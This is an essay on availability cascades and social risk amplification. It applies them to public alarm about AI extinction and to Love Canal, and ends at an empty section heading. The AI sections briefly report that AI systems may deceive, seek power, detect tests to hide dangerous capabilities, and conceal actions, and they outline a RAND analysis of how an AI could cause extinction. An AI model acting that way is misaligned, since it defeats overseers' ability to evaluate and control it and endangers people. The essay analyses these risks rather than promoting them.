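# Availability cascades, the social amplification of risk, and public alarm about AI

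## Public alarm, evidence and the warning that AI could cause extinction

Public alarm about a technology can grow or fade without much change in the evidence about its dangers. Two models, developed from disputes over environmental and industrial hazards, describe how this happens. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes the availability cascade, a self-reinforcing process in which a claim seems more plausible the more people voice it in public. People join in partly because they treat the apparent beliefs of others as information, and partly because they want approval or fear blame. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) traces how signals about a hazard pass through scientists, news media, public agencies, activist groups and circles of friends, all of whom can strengthen or weaken them. This social amplification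 of risk framework (SARF) also covers the consequences of the public response, such as new regulation, lost sales or distrust of institutions.

The cases behind these models were waste dumps, pesticides and nuclear reactors. Since 2023 a different sort of claim, that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction, has drawn public alarm. Some people regard the alarm as a reasonable response to a real danger, and others regard it as hype or panic. The two models can help explain how such alarm spreads, but it is harder to judge whether the alarm is excessive than it was for a pesticide.

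### The availability heuristic

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily instances come to mind, a shortcut called the availability heuristic. It usually works well because common things are generally easier to recall than rare ones. It misleads when something other than frequency, such as vividness or heavy news coverage, makes instances easy to recall.

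In the United States around 1970, asthma killed about 20 times as many people as tornadoes did. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked 111 college students in Oregon which was the more likely cause of death. Only 42 percent chose asthma, and on average the students judged tornadoes nearly three times as deadly. Among members of the local League of Women Voters, whom the researchers considered some of the best-informed people in town, 68 percent chose asthma, but on average they thought it only three and a half times as deadly. Warning people about such biases did not enable them to correct their answers. Lichtenstein and colleagues attributed the errors to several possible sources, including uneven exposure to different kinds of death and the ease of remembering or imagining them. Availability is therefore a plausible explanation of the tornado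 answers, but they do not prove it.

Human extinction is an unusual case for the availability heuristic because nobody can remember an instance of it. But people can imagine one, and ease of imagining works in much the same way as ease of recall. Films about murderous machines might make extinction by AI seem likelier than it is, while the lack of any precedent might make it seem less likely. We cannot tell from the heuristic alone whether the public overestimates or underestimates the risk, if it does either. Sunstein (2005) points out in *Precautions against What?* that what comes to mind also depends partly on people's predispositions, cultural and otherwise. A single warning may therefore leave very different impressions on two audiences.

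### Estimated and perceived risk

Analysts usually calculate an estimated risk by multiplying the probability of an event by the size of the harm. A 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident that would kill 10,000 people equals one expected death, the same as the certain death of one person. By this technical definition, society should be indifferent between the two.

Kasperson and colleagues note that people consider more than the estimated size of a risk, including whether they chose it, whether they can influence it, how familiar it is and whether it could end in catastrophe. Kuran and Sunstein add that a risk is less acceptable when it is human-made, its mechanisms are poorly understood, it endangers future generations or people have little trust in the responsible institutions. Perceived risk is the judgement people form with such considerations in mind. Advanced AI has many of these features: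 it is new and human-made, its workings are poorly understood even by specialists, and an individual can do little about it. Considerable public concern would therefore be likely even if the estimated risk were small.

When the two kinds of risk differ, the public isn't necessarily mistaken. Kasperson and colleagues argue that the technical definition of risk omits some legitimate public concerns, and they reject any division between "true" and "distorted" risk. Kuran and Sunstein agree that priorities should not follow from numbers alone, but they are more willing to call a scare a delusion when the scientific findings go against it. This disagreement matters less for extinction than for a waste dump. Although how much society should give up to avoid a small chance of extinction is partly a question of values, whether a given AI system could kill everyone is a question of fact.

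### The extinction claim

The claim is that AI systems more advanced than today's could cause the death of all humans. It reached a wide public on 30 May 2023 through a one-sentence statement that placed the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no probability, date or explanation of how extinction would happen, so people with very different estimates could sign it.

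The main reason offered for the claim is that people might build a highly capable system whose goals conflict with theirs and be unable to stop it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes two definitions of this loss of control. In the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the term covers risks from humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, with deception and power-seeking among the possible causes. The *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after a summit in 2023, uses the term only for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. Neither definition mentions extinction. A system could escape control and do limited damage, so the claim that loss of control could kill everyone needs a separate argument.

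The main doubt is about that step. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, led a small team that started from the hypothesis that humans are too numerous, dispersed and adaptable for AI to wipe out. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), he explains that the team asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. Firing all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still spare over 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover.

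The team's findings partly contradicted the hypothesis. It concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably be almost completely lethal, although an AI would still have to reach communities that isolated themselves. It also found that a few hundred megatons of certain very powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable. To carry out any such plan, an AI would need the aim of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to win human help and conceal its actions, and the means to continue after society collapsed. Vermeer considers extinction very hard to bring about, but he does not think the idea is absurd. His reasoning covers threats that human analysts can already describe, and those who expect AI to far exceed human abilities will reply that it might find others.

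Alarm about this claim has risen and fallen. After the statement of May 2023, governments met that November for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England and issued a declaration that listed issues of control among the risks of the most advanced systems (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). From 2024, extinction became less prominent in policy. Summits followed in Seoul in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025, and by the time India hosted in 2026, the event was called the AI Impact Summit. The change of name is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the general shift in policy. Alarm rose again in 2026, and the resignation of the AI researcher Jacob Coxon in September became one of its focal points.

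### Why AI is a hard test

Some earlier scares can be checked against later estimates of the risk. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, calculated that Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples, would give cancer to about one in every 4,200 preschool children exposed to it. According to Kuran and Sunstein, the Environmental Protection Agency first put the figure at one in 111,000 and later at one in 250,000, roughly a sixtieth of the group's estimate. A United Nations panel thought even the lowest estimate was too high, while other experts defended the science behind the scare. But the parties were all estimating the same quantity, and they could argue about it using results from experiments on rodents.

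There is no comparable record of past cases from which to calculate the frequency of extinction by AI, and no small-scale experiment that would substitute for one. Tests of AI systems help only in part. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. In February 2026 they judged that AI systems at the time posed no immediate risk of loss of control, and that the likelihood, nature and timing of any future risk remained uncertain.

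Without measurements of the risk, people rely on opinion. In a survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a probability of about 5 percent to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. AlexChalk (2025) cites this figure in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* when asking whether newer surveys agree. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics object that a preoccupation with speculative futures draws attention away from harms AI already does, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Vermeer, who doubts that such forecasts are of much use to policymakers, gives the usual range as 0 to 10 percent by 2100. With a world population of about eight billion, that is between zero and 800 million expected deaths, a range compatible with almost any level of public alarm.

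Forecasts of lesser disasters are easier to check than forecasts of extinction. In May and June 2026, a panel for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62 percent among experts and 70 percent among superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. But one serious industrial accident could meet that condition, and we would learn little from it about the risk of extinction.

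Another problem with using expert opinion as the yardstick is that any cascade that has shaped public belief about AI may also have shaped experts' estimates. AI researchers read one another, work for companies with an interest in the answer and know which views their colleagues respect. In the Alar studies, by contrast, the controversy could not affect how the rodents responded.

### Imitation, truth and policy

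People debating alarm about AI often conflate three questions that require different kinds of evidence: whether the belief spread by imitation, whether it was true, and whether the policy response was sound.

A cascade requires that some people's alarm produces alarm in others. Kuran and Sunstein say explicitly that there is no cascade when an event leads millions of people to see a serious risk simultaneously and independently, even if everyone ends up alarmed. An engineer who becomes worried because respected colleagues are worried is following others, unlike one who becomes worried after testing a model. Following others can be quite reasonable for a person with little information of their own, but it makes the number of worried people weaker evidence of the risk, since a hundred people who have all copied one source supply no more evidence than the source did.

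Whether the belief is true depends on the hazard, not on the people who believe it. The extinction claim is hard to check because it is usually about a probability. If humanity is still alive in 2100, its survival will be consistent with a 5 percent risk and also with no risk.

Neither of these answers can settle policy, which also depends on the drawbacks of each measure. After TWA Flight 800 crashed in 1996, killing all 230 people on board, rumours of a bomb or a missile helped to bring in airport security measures that cost taxpayers an estimated $400 million a year. Kuran and Sunstein, who found no evidence for the rumours, argued that the measures might even cause deaths by leading some travellers to drive, which is more dangerous than flying. The terrorist attacks on American aviation in September 2001 make the policy harder to judge, though they do not make the rumours about Flight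 800 true. Sunstein concludes more generally that precautions create hazards of their own. Vermeer accepts that AI could cause extinction but opposes halting its development, because people care a great deal about the likely benefits. He also recommends safety research to those who reject the extinction claim altogether. Someone who gave more weight to a small chance of losing everything could accept his account of the facts and still support a halt.

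People can copy each other's views whether or not those views are true, so a cascade can produce high or low alarm about a true or false claim. Low alarm can result from an unavailability cascade, the counterpart process in which contrary views and information disappear from public discussion.

| | Alarm high | Alarm low |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim true** | The dangers of smoking in the 1990s, when Kuran and Sunstein counted the campaigns against it among their examples of cascades | The dangers of smoking in the 1980s, which Kasperson and colleagues listed with indoor radon as hazards of low public interest |
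| **Claim false** | Alar in 1989, on the reading of Kuran and Sunstein | A groundless rumour about a food, which people ignore because everyone around them does |

The table shows what is possible but does not establish the cause in each case. Kasperson and colleagues treat the neglect of smoking and radon as attenuation, the weakening of a risk signal, without claiming that people copied one another's indifference. Smoking appears in both columns. Tobacco was killing about 400,000 Americans a year by the 1990s and had been deadly long before the campaigns against it gained strength, so neither the earlier calm nor the later alarm was a reliable guide to the danger.

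## How an availability cascade works

Kuran and Sunstein begin by distinguishing what people think about a risk from what they say about it. A woman who lives near a waste dump may tell neighbours and reporters that it is more or less dangerous than she privately believes. Her private and public views on what the government should do may also differ. Preference falsification means publicly stating a preference that differs from one's private one. Knowledge falsification means doing the same with a factual belief, such as whether the water is safe. Neither term implies wrongdoing. Someone who knows little about a subject and goes along with the specialists in a meeting is falsifying his knowledge, and the meeting may go better as a result. Mild forms include keeping a doubt to oneself or describing slight concern as great fear.

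People can influence strangers only through the judgements they express publicly, which may differ from their private ones. If an official studies the data and decides that a dump is harmless, but tells the public that she is deeply worried, the public learns only that she is worried. Listeners take such statements partly as evidence about the risk, which can produce an informational cascade, and partly as a guide to what they can safely say themselves, which can produce a reputational cascade. Kuran and Sunstein think that the two nearly always occur together, but each is easier to understand separately.

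### Learning from other people's alarm

Most people judge most risks second-hand, because investigating them takes time and skill. Kuran and Sunstein imagine five friends who hear that a dump is dangerous. Ames says he believes it. Barr would normally have serious doubts but believes it because Ames seems to. Cotton, who would have called the idea silly, starts to take it seriously after noticing that Ames and Barr believe it, and Douglas accepts it without further thought. When Entin hears of it, all his friends agree, and he assumes they can't all be wrong.

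*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models this process mathematically. People decide one after another whether to adopt a behaviour, such as saying that the dump is dangerous. At the outset, danger and safety are equally likely. Each person receives a private signal that is right with probability p > ½, and sees what earlier people decided but not their signals. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

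Suppose the dump really is dangerous. The first person follows her own signal, so the second can work out what it was. If his signal agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and he tosses the coin. If the first two people both raise the alarm, the third should join them even if her own signal points to safety, because with p = 0.7 she should still put the chance of danger at about 57 percent. Since she would raise the alarm whatever her signal, the fourth person learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him, so the alarm cascades as each of them raises it regardless of their own signal.

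After two people, the probabilities are:

- correct cascade: p² + p(1 − p)/2 = p(p + 1)/2
- wrong cascade: (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)/2 = (1 − p)(2 − p)/2
- no cascade yet: p(1 − p)

If the first two people disagree, their choices cancel out and the third person is in the same position as the first. The same probabilities then apply to each new pair, so a cascade is almost certain to form eventually. The chance that it will be wrong is the probability of a wrong cascade divided by the probability of a cascade of either kind.

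| Accuracy of each signal (p) | Correct after two people | Wrong after two people | None after two people | Wrong eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 48% | 28% | 24% | 37% |
| 0.7 | 59.5% | 19.5% | 21% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 85.5% | 5.5% | 9% | 6% |

With p = 0.7, a crowd of any size is right about 75 percent of the time, hardly better than the 70 percent one person would manage alone. If 101 people voted using only their own signals, the majority would be right more than 99.9 percent of the time. The crowd has the information, but most of it is never revealed. Poor information doesn't delay a cascade for long, either. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that even when the signals are barely better than guesses, the chance that no cascade has formed after ten people is below 0.1 percent.

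The result depends on people seeing each other's decisions but not their evidence. If everyone in the model can see all the earlier signals, a long enough run of contrary signals changes people's behaviour. Real arguments about risk fall between these two cases, because people give reasons, but often ones they have taken from someone else without checking.

The people in the model are also probably better at discounting a crowd than real people are. They understand that everyone after the first two is copying, so they draw the same conclusion from three alarmed people as from three million. Kuran and Sunstein describe people whose confidence keeps rising with the number of apparent believers. They also cite psychological experiments in which repetition alone made a claim seem more valid, and they attribute this to the availability heuristic, because a claim comes to mind more easily the more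 often people hear it. If they are right, a real cascade can produce much more confidence than the model allows.

### Speaking for approval

In a purely reputational cascade, people need not change their beliefs. They want others to think well of them, so approval encourages some statements and disapproval discourages others. Once most people are alarmed, only those who counsel calm have to explain themselves, so some people join in to avoid an argument. According to Kuran and Sunstein, the pressure depends on who speaks and how strongly, as well as on how many speak. A senior official's view counts for more than a clerk's, and five people passionate about recycling may exert more pressure than fifty mildly in favour. People can also gain approval by criticising dissenters they privately agree with, which makes dissent riskier for the next person.

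People may respond to public pressure before it exists. An official who considers a chemical spill harmless may express concern in case the public later decides that it was dangerous. Kuran and Sunstein call this reputational insurance. If the spill proves harmless, she gets no credit for having judged it correctly from the start.

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) modelled how such behaviour adds up across a group. His main example was a riot. A person's threshold is the proportion of the group he would have to see join before he joined too. Instigators have a threshold of zero, and people who would never riot have one of 100 percent.

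Suppose ten people will each call a dump dangerous once enough others have done so. Their thresholds, the number of others who must speak first, run from 0 to 9. The person with threshold 0 speaks, which prompts the person with threshold 1, and the chain continues until all ten have spoken. If the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first person would still speak, but no one else would have a threshold low enough to follow, and the other nine would stay silent. The average threshold would have risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. An observer who counted voices would see unanimous alarm in the first group and a single eccentric in the second, although the two groups have almost identical attitudes.

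This extreme sensitivity comes partly from assuming that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make the outcome less sensitive to small changes in thresholds. In the second group, if any of the nine silent people spoke before their threshold was reached, there would be two voices, enough to prompt the two people with threshold 2 to speak, and then everyone else. A chance remark could thus restart a stalled cascade, and groups with similar attitudes would more often reach the same outcome.

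An observer cannot infer a person's motive from his threshold. He might wait for four others to speak because four opinions would convince him or because he would feel safe speaking fifth, and people would speak in the same order either way.

### How the two parts reinforce each other

In another of Kuran and Sunstein's examples, A and B say that a site is contaminated. C is unconvinced but agrees aloud because he does not want to seem stupid or callous. D sees three people who seem worried and becomes worried herself, though she would have felt safe if C had told her his doubts. She will pass on her worry sincerely, even though C only feigned his. Even listeners who suspect that some of the alarm is feigned may not discount it enough.

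The two parts can also work against each other. If a powerful but notoriously dishonest lobbyist says that a chemical is safe, people may doubt him but still find it prudent to agree in public. This could hide a serious danger. A cascade is most powerful when a claim becomes more believable and safer to repeat at the same time.

Availability entrepreneurs, the people or groups who try to start or steer cascades, work on both parts. They publicise selected incidents, compare a new hazard with a notorious old one and make opponents look heartless or corrupt. Kuran and Sunstein suspect that most of them more or less believe what they say, because they too spend time with people who share their fears. Their aims may also be honourable. American suicide hotlines encouraged the false belief that the suicide rate is unusually high around Christmas, which helped them raise money at the time of year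 when people give most. Kuran and Sunstein accept that the donations may still have saved more lives than were lost because of the publicity.

As one view becomes more available, its rivals become less so, a process called an unavailability cascade. The woman near the dump might at first think her neighbours are overreacting, share her doubts with other sceptics and read editorials that agree with her. As the cascade grows, she meets fewer sceptics and sees fewer of these editorials, and she begins to wonder whether she has missed something obvious. Eventually she joins in, which leaves the remaining sceptics with one fewer ally. The process can change what people think as well as what they say, because people who never hear doubts may stop having them. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, which Kuran and Sunstein cite, volunteers often agreed with an obviously wrong answer about the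 length of a line when everyone else in the room gave it, but rarely when one other person disagreed. Losing the last open dissenter may therefore matter more than losing the first.

People discount sources they distrust, so a belief can spread through one group without spreading further. Kuran and Sunstein call this a local cascade, and their examples of beliefs that might spread this way include that global warming is a fraud and that all pesticides are gravely dangerous. Within such a group, disapproval from the rest of society may even raise a person's standing. A country with local cascades can look evenly divided while people on each side disagree very little among themselves. A small group that resists the majority's cascade may be closer to the truth, or it may have a cascade of its own.

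### Why the consensus can collapse

A consensus that rests on little information should be easy to disturb. In the model of Bikhchandani and colleagues with p = 0.7, suppose a million people have followed the first two in raising the alarm. A public report then appears that points to safety but is no more reliable than one person's signal. Because the million followers added no evidence, anyone whose own signal also points to safety should now put the chance of danger at about 36 percent and not join in.

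Reputational pressure, by contrast, can make a consensus hard to dislodge. Bikhchandani and colleagues argue that punishing people who deviate tends to produce conformity that small shocks cannot break. Kuran and Sunstein likewise expect a consensus to survive good evidence against it, because a person who learns that the fear was groundless would still lose standing by saying so and is unlikely to change the debate alone. Young people who never lived through the original scare then accept the consensus.

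But Kuran and Sunstein think that such a consensus can collapse suddenly if some event exposes hidden doubts and each doubter discovers that there are others. The pressure may then reverse. In the early 1970s few people considered second-hand smoke a health hazard, and those who did risked an angry reply if they asked a smoker to move. By 1999 smokers risked ostracism if they called second-hand smoke harmless. Kuran and Sunstein say that opinion changed much faster than the scientific evidence accumulated. The example also shows that a sudden reversal is not evidence that the new belief is false.

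### Cascades and independent reactions: TWA Flight 800

The crash of TWA Flight 800 shows how hard it can be to tell a cascade from many people reacting separately to the same news. A plane crash is vivid enough to make flying seem dangerous to each viewer, even if viewers never consult one another. Such independent reactions are not a cascade, but Kuran and Sunstein accept that they can have social effects and even produce new laws.

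Kuran and Sunstein count the response to the crash of TWA Flight 800 as an unusually quick cascade. Officials apparently did not believe the rumours of terrorism but pretended to take them seriously, because a denial would have seemed callous or reckless. A White House commission proposed extra security measures 45 days after its creation, and President Clinton signed most of them into law within another month. The cause of the crash was still unknown when Kuran and Sunstein wrote, although investigators had recovered about 95 percent of the wreckage.

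The account is plausible, but the evidence for a cascade is thin. Kuran and Sunstein mention "indications" that officials doubted the terrorism theory but do not say what those indications were. They also do not measure how much of the public's fear came from the crash and how much from other people's fear. To separate the two, we would want to compare people who knew only of the crash with people who had also heard others react to it. The speed of the new laws does not show that there was a cascade, since politicians might have acted just as fast if millions of travellers had become frightened independently.

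### Criteria for recognising a cascade

Kuran and Sunstein's mechanism implies five cascade criteria to look for in real episodes, although they do not provide a test themselves.

| Criterion | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Little private information | Most people who voice the belief have not examined the hazard and rely on what others say | Most have direct evidence of their own, such as measurements or test results |
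| Sequential, interdependent responses | People join at different times, after exposure to others' views | People react at once to the same event, or those who have not heard others' views are just as alarmed |
| A gap between private and public views | Anonymous answers differ from public statements | The same people give the same answers with and without anonymity |
| Dissent growing rarer | Critics fall silent or change sides although the evidence has not changed | Open criticism holds steady or grows as alarm spreads |
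| Fragility | Opinion shifts sharply after a small piece of news or one prominent defection | Opinion changes only in proportion to the evidence |

The second criterion, interdependence, is essential because there is no cascade without it. It is also the hardest to establish afterward, since people may honestly misremember why they changed their minds. People must also differ in how readily they respond, or everyone would shift at the same moment. But staggered timing alone is weak evidence of a cascade, because a news story also reaches people who aren't influencing one another on different days.

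A gap between private and public views is evidence only of the reputational part of a cascade, because in a purely informational cascade everyone sincerely believes what they say. The gap can also close as doubts disappear, so an anonymous survey taken years later might find no gap even if there was a large one at the start. Kuran and Sunstein recommend anonymous polls to governments that want to know what citizens really think. The same polls would help to detect a cascade if conducted while the alarm is growing.

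Dissent may become rarer because the evidence has settled the question. Few doctors now deny that smoking causes cancer, and this does not suggest that doubters are afraid to speak. A decline in dissent counts towards a cascade only if it is faster than the evidence justifies, so anyone applying this criterion has to know something about the hazard itself. In a local cascade, dissent should become rarer within each group even if the two groups go on disagreeing.

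Fragility is the least useful of the five criteria for judging a belief that is still widely held. Nobody can see that a consensus is fragile until something disturbs it, and Kuran and Sunstein accept that the pressures behind it can keep it in place indefinitely. Fragility is more informative if we ask what kind of news weakens the consensus. New evidence about the hazard should disturb an informational cascade, whereas a reputational one should be more sensitive to evidence about other people, such as a poll showing that half of them have private doubts.

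### Whether the theory can be refuted

If the theory fits both beliefs that collapse and beliefs that endure, a reader may reasonably ask what would not fit it. Kuran and Sunstein say that their argument does not depend on the examples they chose, and that a reader who thinks the science justified the policy in one case disagrees only with their reading of that case. This is a fair reply about a single case, since one bad example cannot show that cascades never happen. But if they could give the same reply about every example, we would learn nothing about the world from the theory.

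The theory also allows for expected cascades that fail to develop. By the late 1980s the American media had reported for years on the danger of unprotected sex between men during the AIDS epidemic, yet a significant share of gay men still took the risk. Kuran and Sunstein reply that other forces, including sexual desire and group norms, can outweigh available information. They add that small accidents of history can decide whether a cascade develops, and that people cannot always identify these accidents afterwards. They can therefore explain why a cascade did or did not develop, but often could not have predicted which would happen.

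The formal models are different because their results follow from their assumptions. The 25 percent chance of a wrong cascade follows arithmetically from the assumptions of Bikhchandani and colleagues, so no observation of a waste dump could refute it. Observation can show, however, that people in a given episode did not meet those assumptions, perhaps because they saw each other's evidence or had good information of their own.

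That leaves two testable claims. The first is that a particular episode was a cascade. An investigator who fixed the criteria in advance would have to reject this claim if well-informed people had reached the same view independently and repeated it in anonymous surveys. The second is that cascades are a major influence on public alarm and regulation. If so, hazards with similar evidence behind them should often draw very different responses. Finding that alarm closely followed the best estimates of risk across many hazards and countries would seriously weaken this claim.

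Kuran and Sunstein find large differences in how people and governments respond to risks. In 1998, Americans were fairly relaxed about genetically altered food, while consumers across Europe strongly opposed it. American rules on steering columns and space heaters cost about $100,000 for each life saved, and rules on certain carcinogens cost well over $10 million, although not everyone accepts such figures. We would expect differences like these if cascades were common, but they don't show that cascades were the cause, because industry lobbying or a greater dread of cancer than of car accidents could also produce them.

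## Love Canal, 1976 to 1980

Love Canal was a chemical dump in a residential neighbourhood of Niagara Falls, New York. It is Kuran and Sunstein's longest example of an availability cascade, and they argue that it led the United States to spend billions of dollars on an unproven danger. The canal began as a trench that William T. Love dug in the 1890s for a hydroelectric scheme and then abandoned. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company filled it with more than 21,000 tons of waste, covered it with dirt and sold the site to the city's Board of Education for one dollar. The site became a school and a playground, with more than 200 houses around it.

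### How the alarm grew

After several unusually wet years, the canal overflowed in 1976. That year the state's environmental agency identified it as a major source of Mirex, an insecticide that had turned up in fish from Lake Ontario. The local press reported residents' accounts of burnt children, sickening smells and black sludge, which made the danger easy to picture. Tests then found low levels of carcinogens in basements near the dump. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed the findings in early 1978 but did not consider the levels threatening. Kuran and Sunstein suspect that officials did little else to calm people because they expected the anxiety to pass and feared that reassurance would cause distrust.

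In June 1978 the newspaper stories alarmed Lois Gibbs, a housewife who lived nearby. She took a petition door to door and became president of the Love Canal Homeowners Association, which had about 500 member families according to the *Love Canal Factpack*, published by CHEJ, the campaign group Gibbs later founded. Kuran and Sunstein call her a leading availability entrepreneur. They see the informational part of the cascade in the residents' meetings and conversations, which soon spread the news even to people who had stayed at home. The local health department cited studies that had found no sign of leukaemia, but it did not explain the figures, and one mother of three sick children burst into tears when she saw them. Gibbs also urged residents to tell doctors and officials about every suspected abnormality, even an increase from three pimples to five. Such advice could increase reports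 of illness even if people's health had not changed.

In early August the state health commissioner, Robert Whalen, declared an emergency. He told residents to stay out of their basements and not to eat food from their gardens, and he sought the temporary relocation of pregnant women and children under two. This increased the alarm, because families who were not being moved asked why the dump was safe for them. President Carter declared a federal emergency within days. Governor Hugh Carey, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families at the state's expense. Kuran and Sunstein attribute his response largely to political survival, which would make it part of the cascade's reputational side.

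Scientists who re-examined the evidence soon suggested that people were exaggerating the danger, and Carey softened his statements. But in September Whalen published a report that called Love Canal a "public health time bomb", and in early 1979 Congress heard of very high rates of miscarriage, nervous breakdown and urinary disease. According to Kuran and Sunstein, anyone who questioned these figures risked being called an accessory to a cover-up, so doubts became harder to voice and to hear. Commentators compared the site to an industrial Vietnam, since dioxin, one of the chemicals at issue, was also in the herbicide Agent Orange. Kuran and Sunstein think that people did not discount such comparisons enough. Meanwhile, Gibbs's group took a child's coffin and an adult's coffin to the state capitol to stay in the news.

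A study that the Justice Department commissioned in January 1980 reported chromosomal abnormalities in 11 of 36 residents. Someone leaked it before the EPA had obtained a scientific review, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page in May. Shortly afterwards, a group of residents held two EPA officials hostage at the association's headquarters. The next day Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. The EPA announced the move as temporary, but Carey, whose support Carter needed for the Democratic nomination, later obtained $15 million in federal aid to help buy the families new homes. A scientific panel that Carey had set up endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but it had little influence on events.

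Later in 1980 Congress passed the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation and Liability Act, usually called Superfund, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to deal with hazardous waste sites. The EPA had been drafting such a law before Love Canal became national news, but Kuran and Sunstein consider the publicity crucial to its passage. In polls at the time, 80 percent of Americans wanted prompt federal action on abandoned dumps. Clapp (2009) notes in *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished* that similar cases in other communities also led to the congressional hearings behind the law.

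### Whether officials hid their doubts

Kuran and Sunstein write that officials and others were "plainly" falsifying their knowledge and preferences at Love Canal. They cite nothing for this and do not name an official who said one thing in public and another in private. Their description of officials endorsing reports they know to be suspect is hypothetical. They do establish a motive, since Carey had an election to win and residents screamed at him that he was killing their children. But a governor who was sincerely worried, or who was unsure and preferred to be careful, might have acted the same way.

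People also continued to express doubt in public. The EPA described the contamination as unthreatening, the local health department cited reassuring studies, Carey toned down his claims and his panel rejected the alarming reports. Kuran and Sunstein may be right that these doubts had little influence, but that doesn't show that people were afraid to express them.

The informational part has better support, since Gibbs's memoir describes how worry spread by word of mouth. However, one of Kuran and Sunstein's examples is unconvincing. They say that the fears of Barbara Quimby, a resident who wept on national television, came entirely from acquaintances and the media. But by their own account, the chromosome study had reported abnormalities in her chromosomes. Although the study was poor, being told of that result gave her a reason to be afraid besides her neighbours' alarm.

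Residents also had some evidence from their own senses. *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea et al., 2009) mentions reports of chemical odours, minor explosions and fires before 1976. A smell of chemicals in the basement is good evidence that something has escaped, but it is little help in judging the dose or the likely harm, so residents had to rely on other people for that.

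### The evidence behind Kuran and Sunstein's verdict

Kuran and Sunstein conclude that the contamination, "assuming it occurred", had never been proved to pose a significant risk to anyone. They take much of the story from Gibbs's books, but they also rely heavily on *But Is It True?* (1995), a sceptical book about environmental and health scares by the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. It is their source for the claim that later reviewers had discredited the 1979 health data and the chromosome study, and for the two federal reports of 1982 that found the area safe. For the state's health studies, they cite a booklet on "unfounded health scares" by the American Council on Science and Health. Wildavsky and the Council had already taken a side, though secondary accounts like theirs can still be accurate.

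Wildavsky's side was right about the chromosome study. Gensburg and colleagues note that it used volunteers, had no control group and did not conceal from the laboratory whose samples it was testing. A well-designed study in 1984 compared residents with people from another neighbourhood in the same county and found no excess of abnormalities. Some other health data were no better. *Love Canal, Three Decades Later*, a sceptical article in the magazine *Reason*, quotes a panel of five scientists who found one survey of residents' illnesses "literally impossible to interpret".

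But Kuran and Sunstein also say that the state's studies had uncovered no abnormal health trends, a claim that was too strong even in 1999. *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents, Niagara Falls, New York* (Austin et al., 2011) describes two studies from the mid-1980s that compared babies' birth weights. Neither found more underweight babies near the canal than in an outside group, but both found more among the owners of "wet" homes, where water might have carried chemicals from the dump, than among the owners of "dry" ones. The results were therefore mixed, though the evidence of harm was weak because wetness was a crude measure of exposure.

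The EPA conducted the largest study behind the verdict, collecting about 6,000 samples in the summer and autumn of 1980 to help decide whether people could live in the emergency area. It did this under what it called "severe time constraints". Kuran and Sunstein quote the EPA's 1982 conclusion that there was "no evidence of environmental contamination". They also quote the Department of Health and Human Services, which found the area as habitable as the comparison areas.

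New York's two senators then asked the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on scientific questions, to examine the case, which it did in *Habitability of the Love Canal Area* (1983). According to Planet Waves, a website hostile to the EPA, the office found that the EPA's work was not complete or careful enough to support a conclusion about habitability. It reportedly objected in particular that nobody had traced how chemicals might have moved from the dump into nearby yards and streets. *A Study of Statistical Aspects of the Love Canal Environmental Monitoring Study* (1986) gives the criticism some independent support. It argues that the EPA's design probably had little power to detect differences between the areas it sampled, and that no decision about habitability was possible without a fuller study.

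A large study that finds no difference can be less reassuring than it sounds if its statistical power is low. Suppose a chemical is present in 10 percent of homes near a dump and 5 percent of homes elsewhere. A study that tested 50 homes in each area would find the chemical in about five homes near the dump and two or three elsewhere, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Thousands of samples do not solve this problem if investigators must divide them among many chemicals, places and types of material.

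Later studies also provide strong evidence that contamination occurred. *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2008) describes more than 800 air samples from 400 houses, with the highest levels of two industrial chemicals in the homes nearest the landfill. Austin and colleagues report that three of the eight chemicals tested for in former residents' stored blood were detectable in most people. Levels of two of the three were higher in those who had lived closest to the canal. These results show that residents were exposed, but not that the doses were harmful.

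### The state's follow-up of former residents

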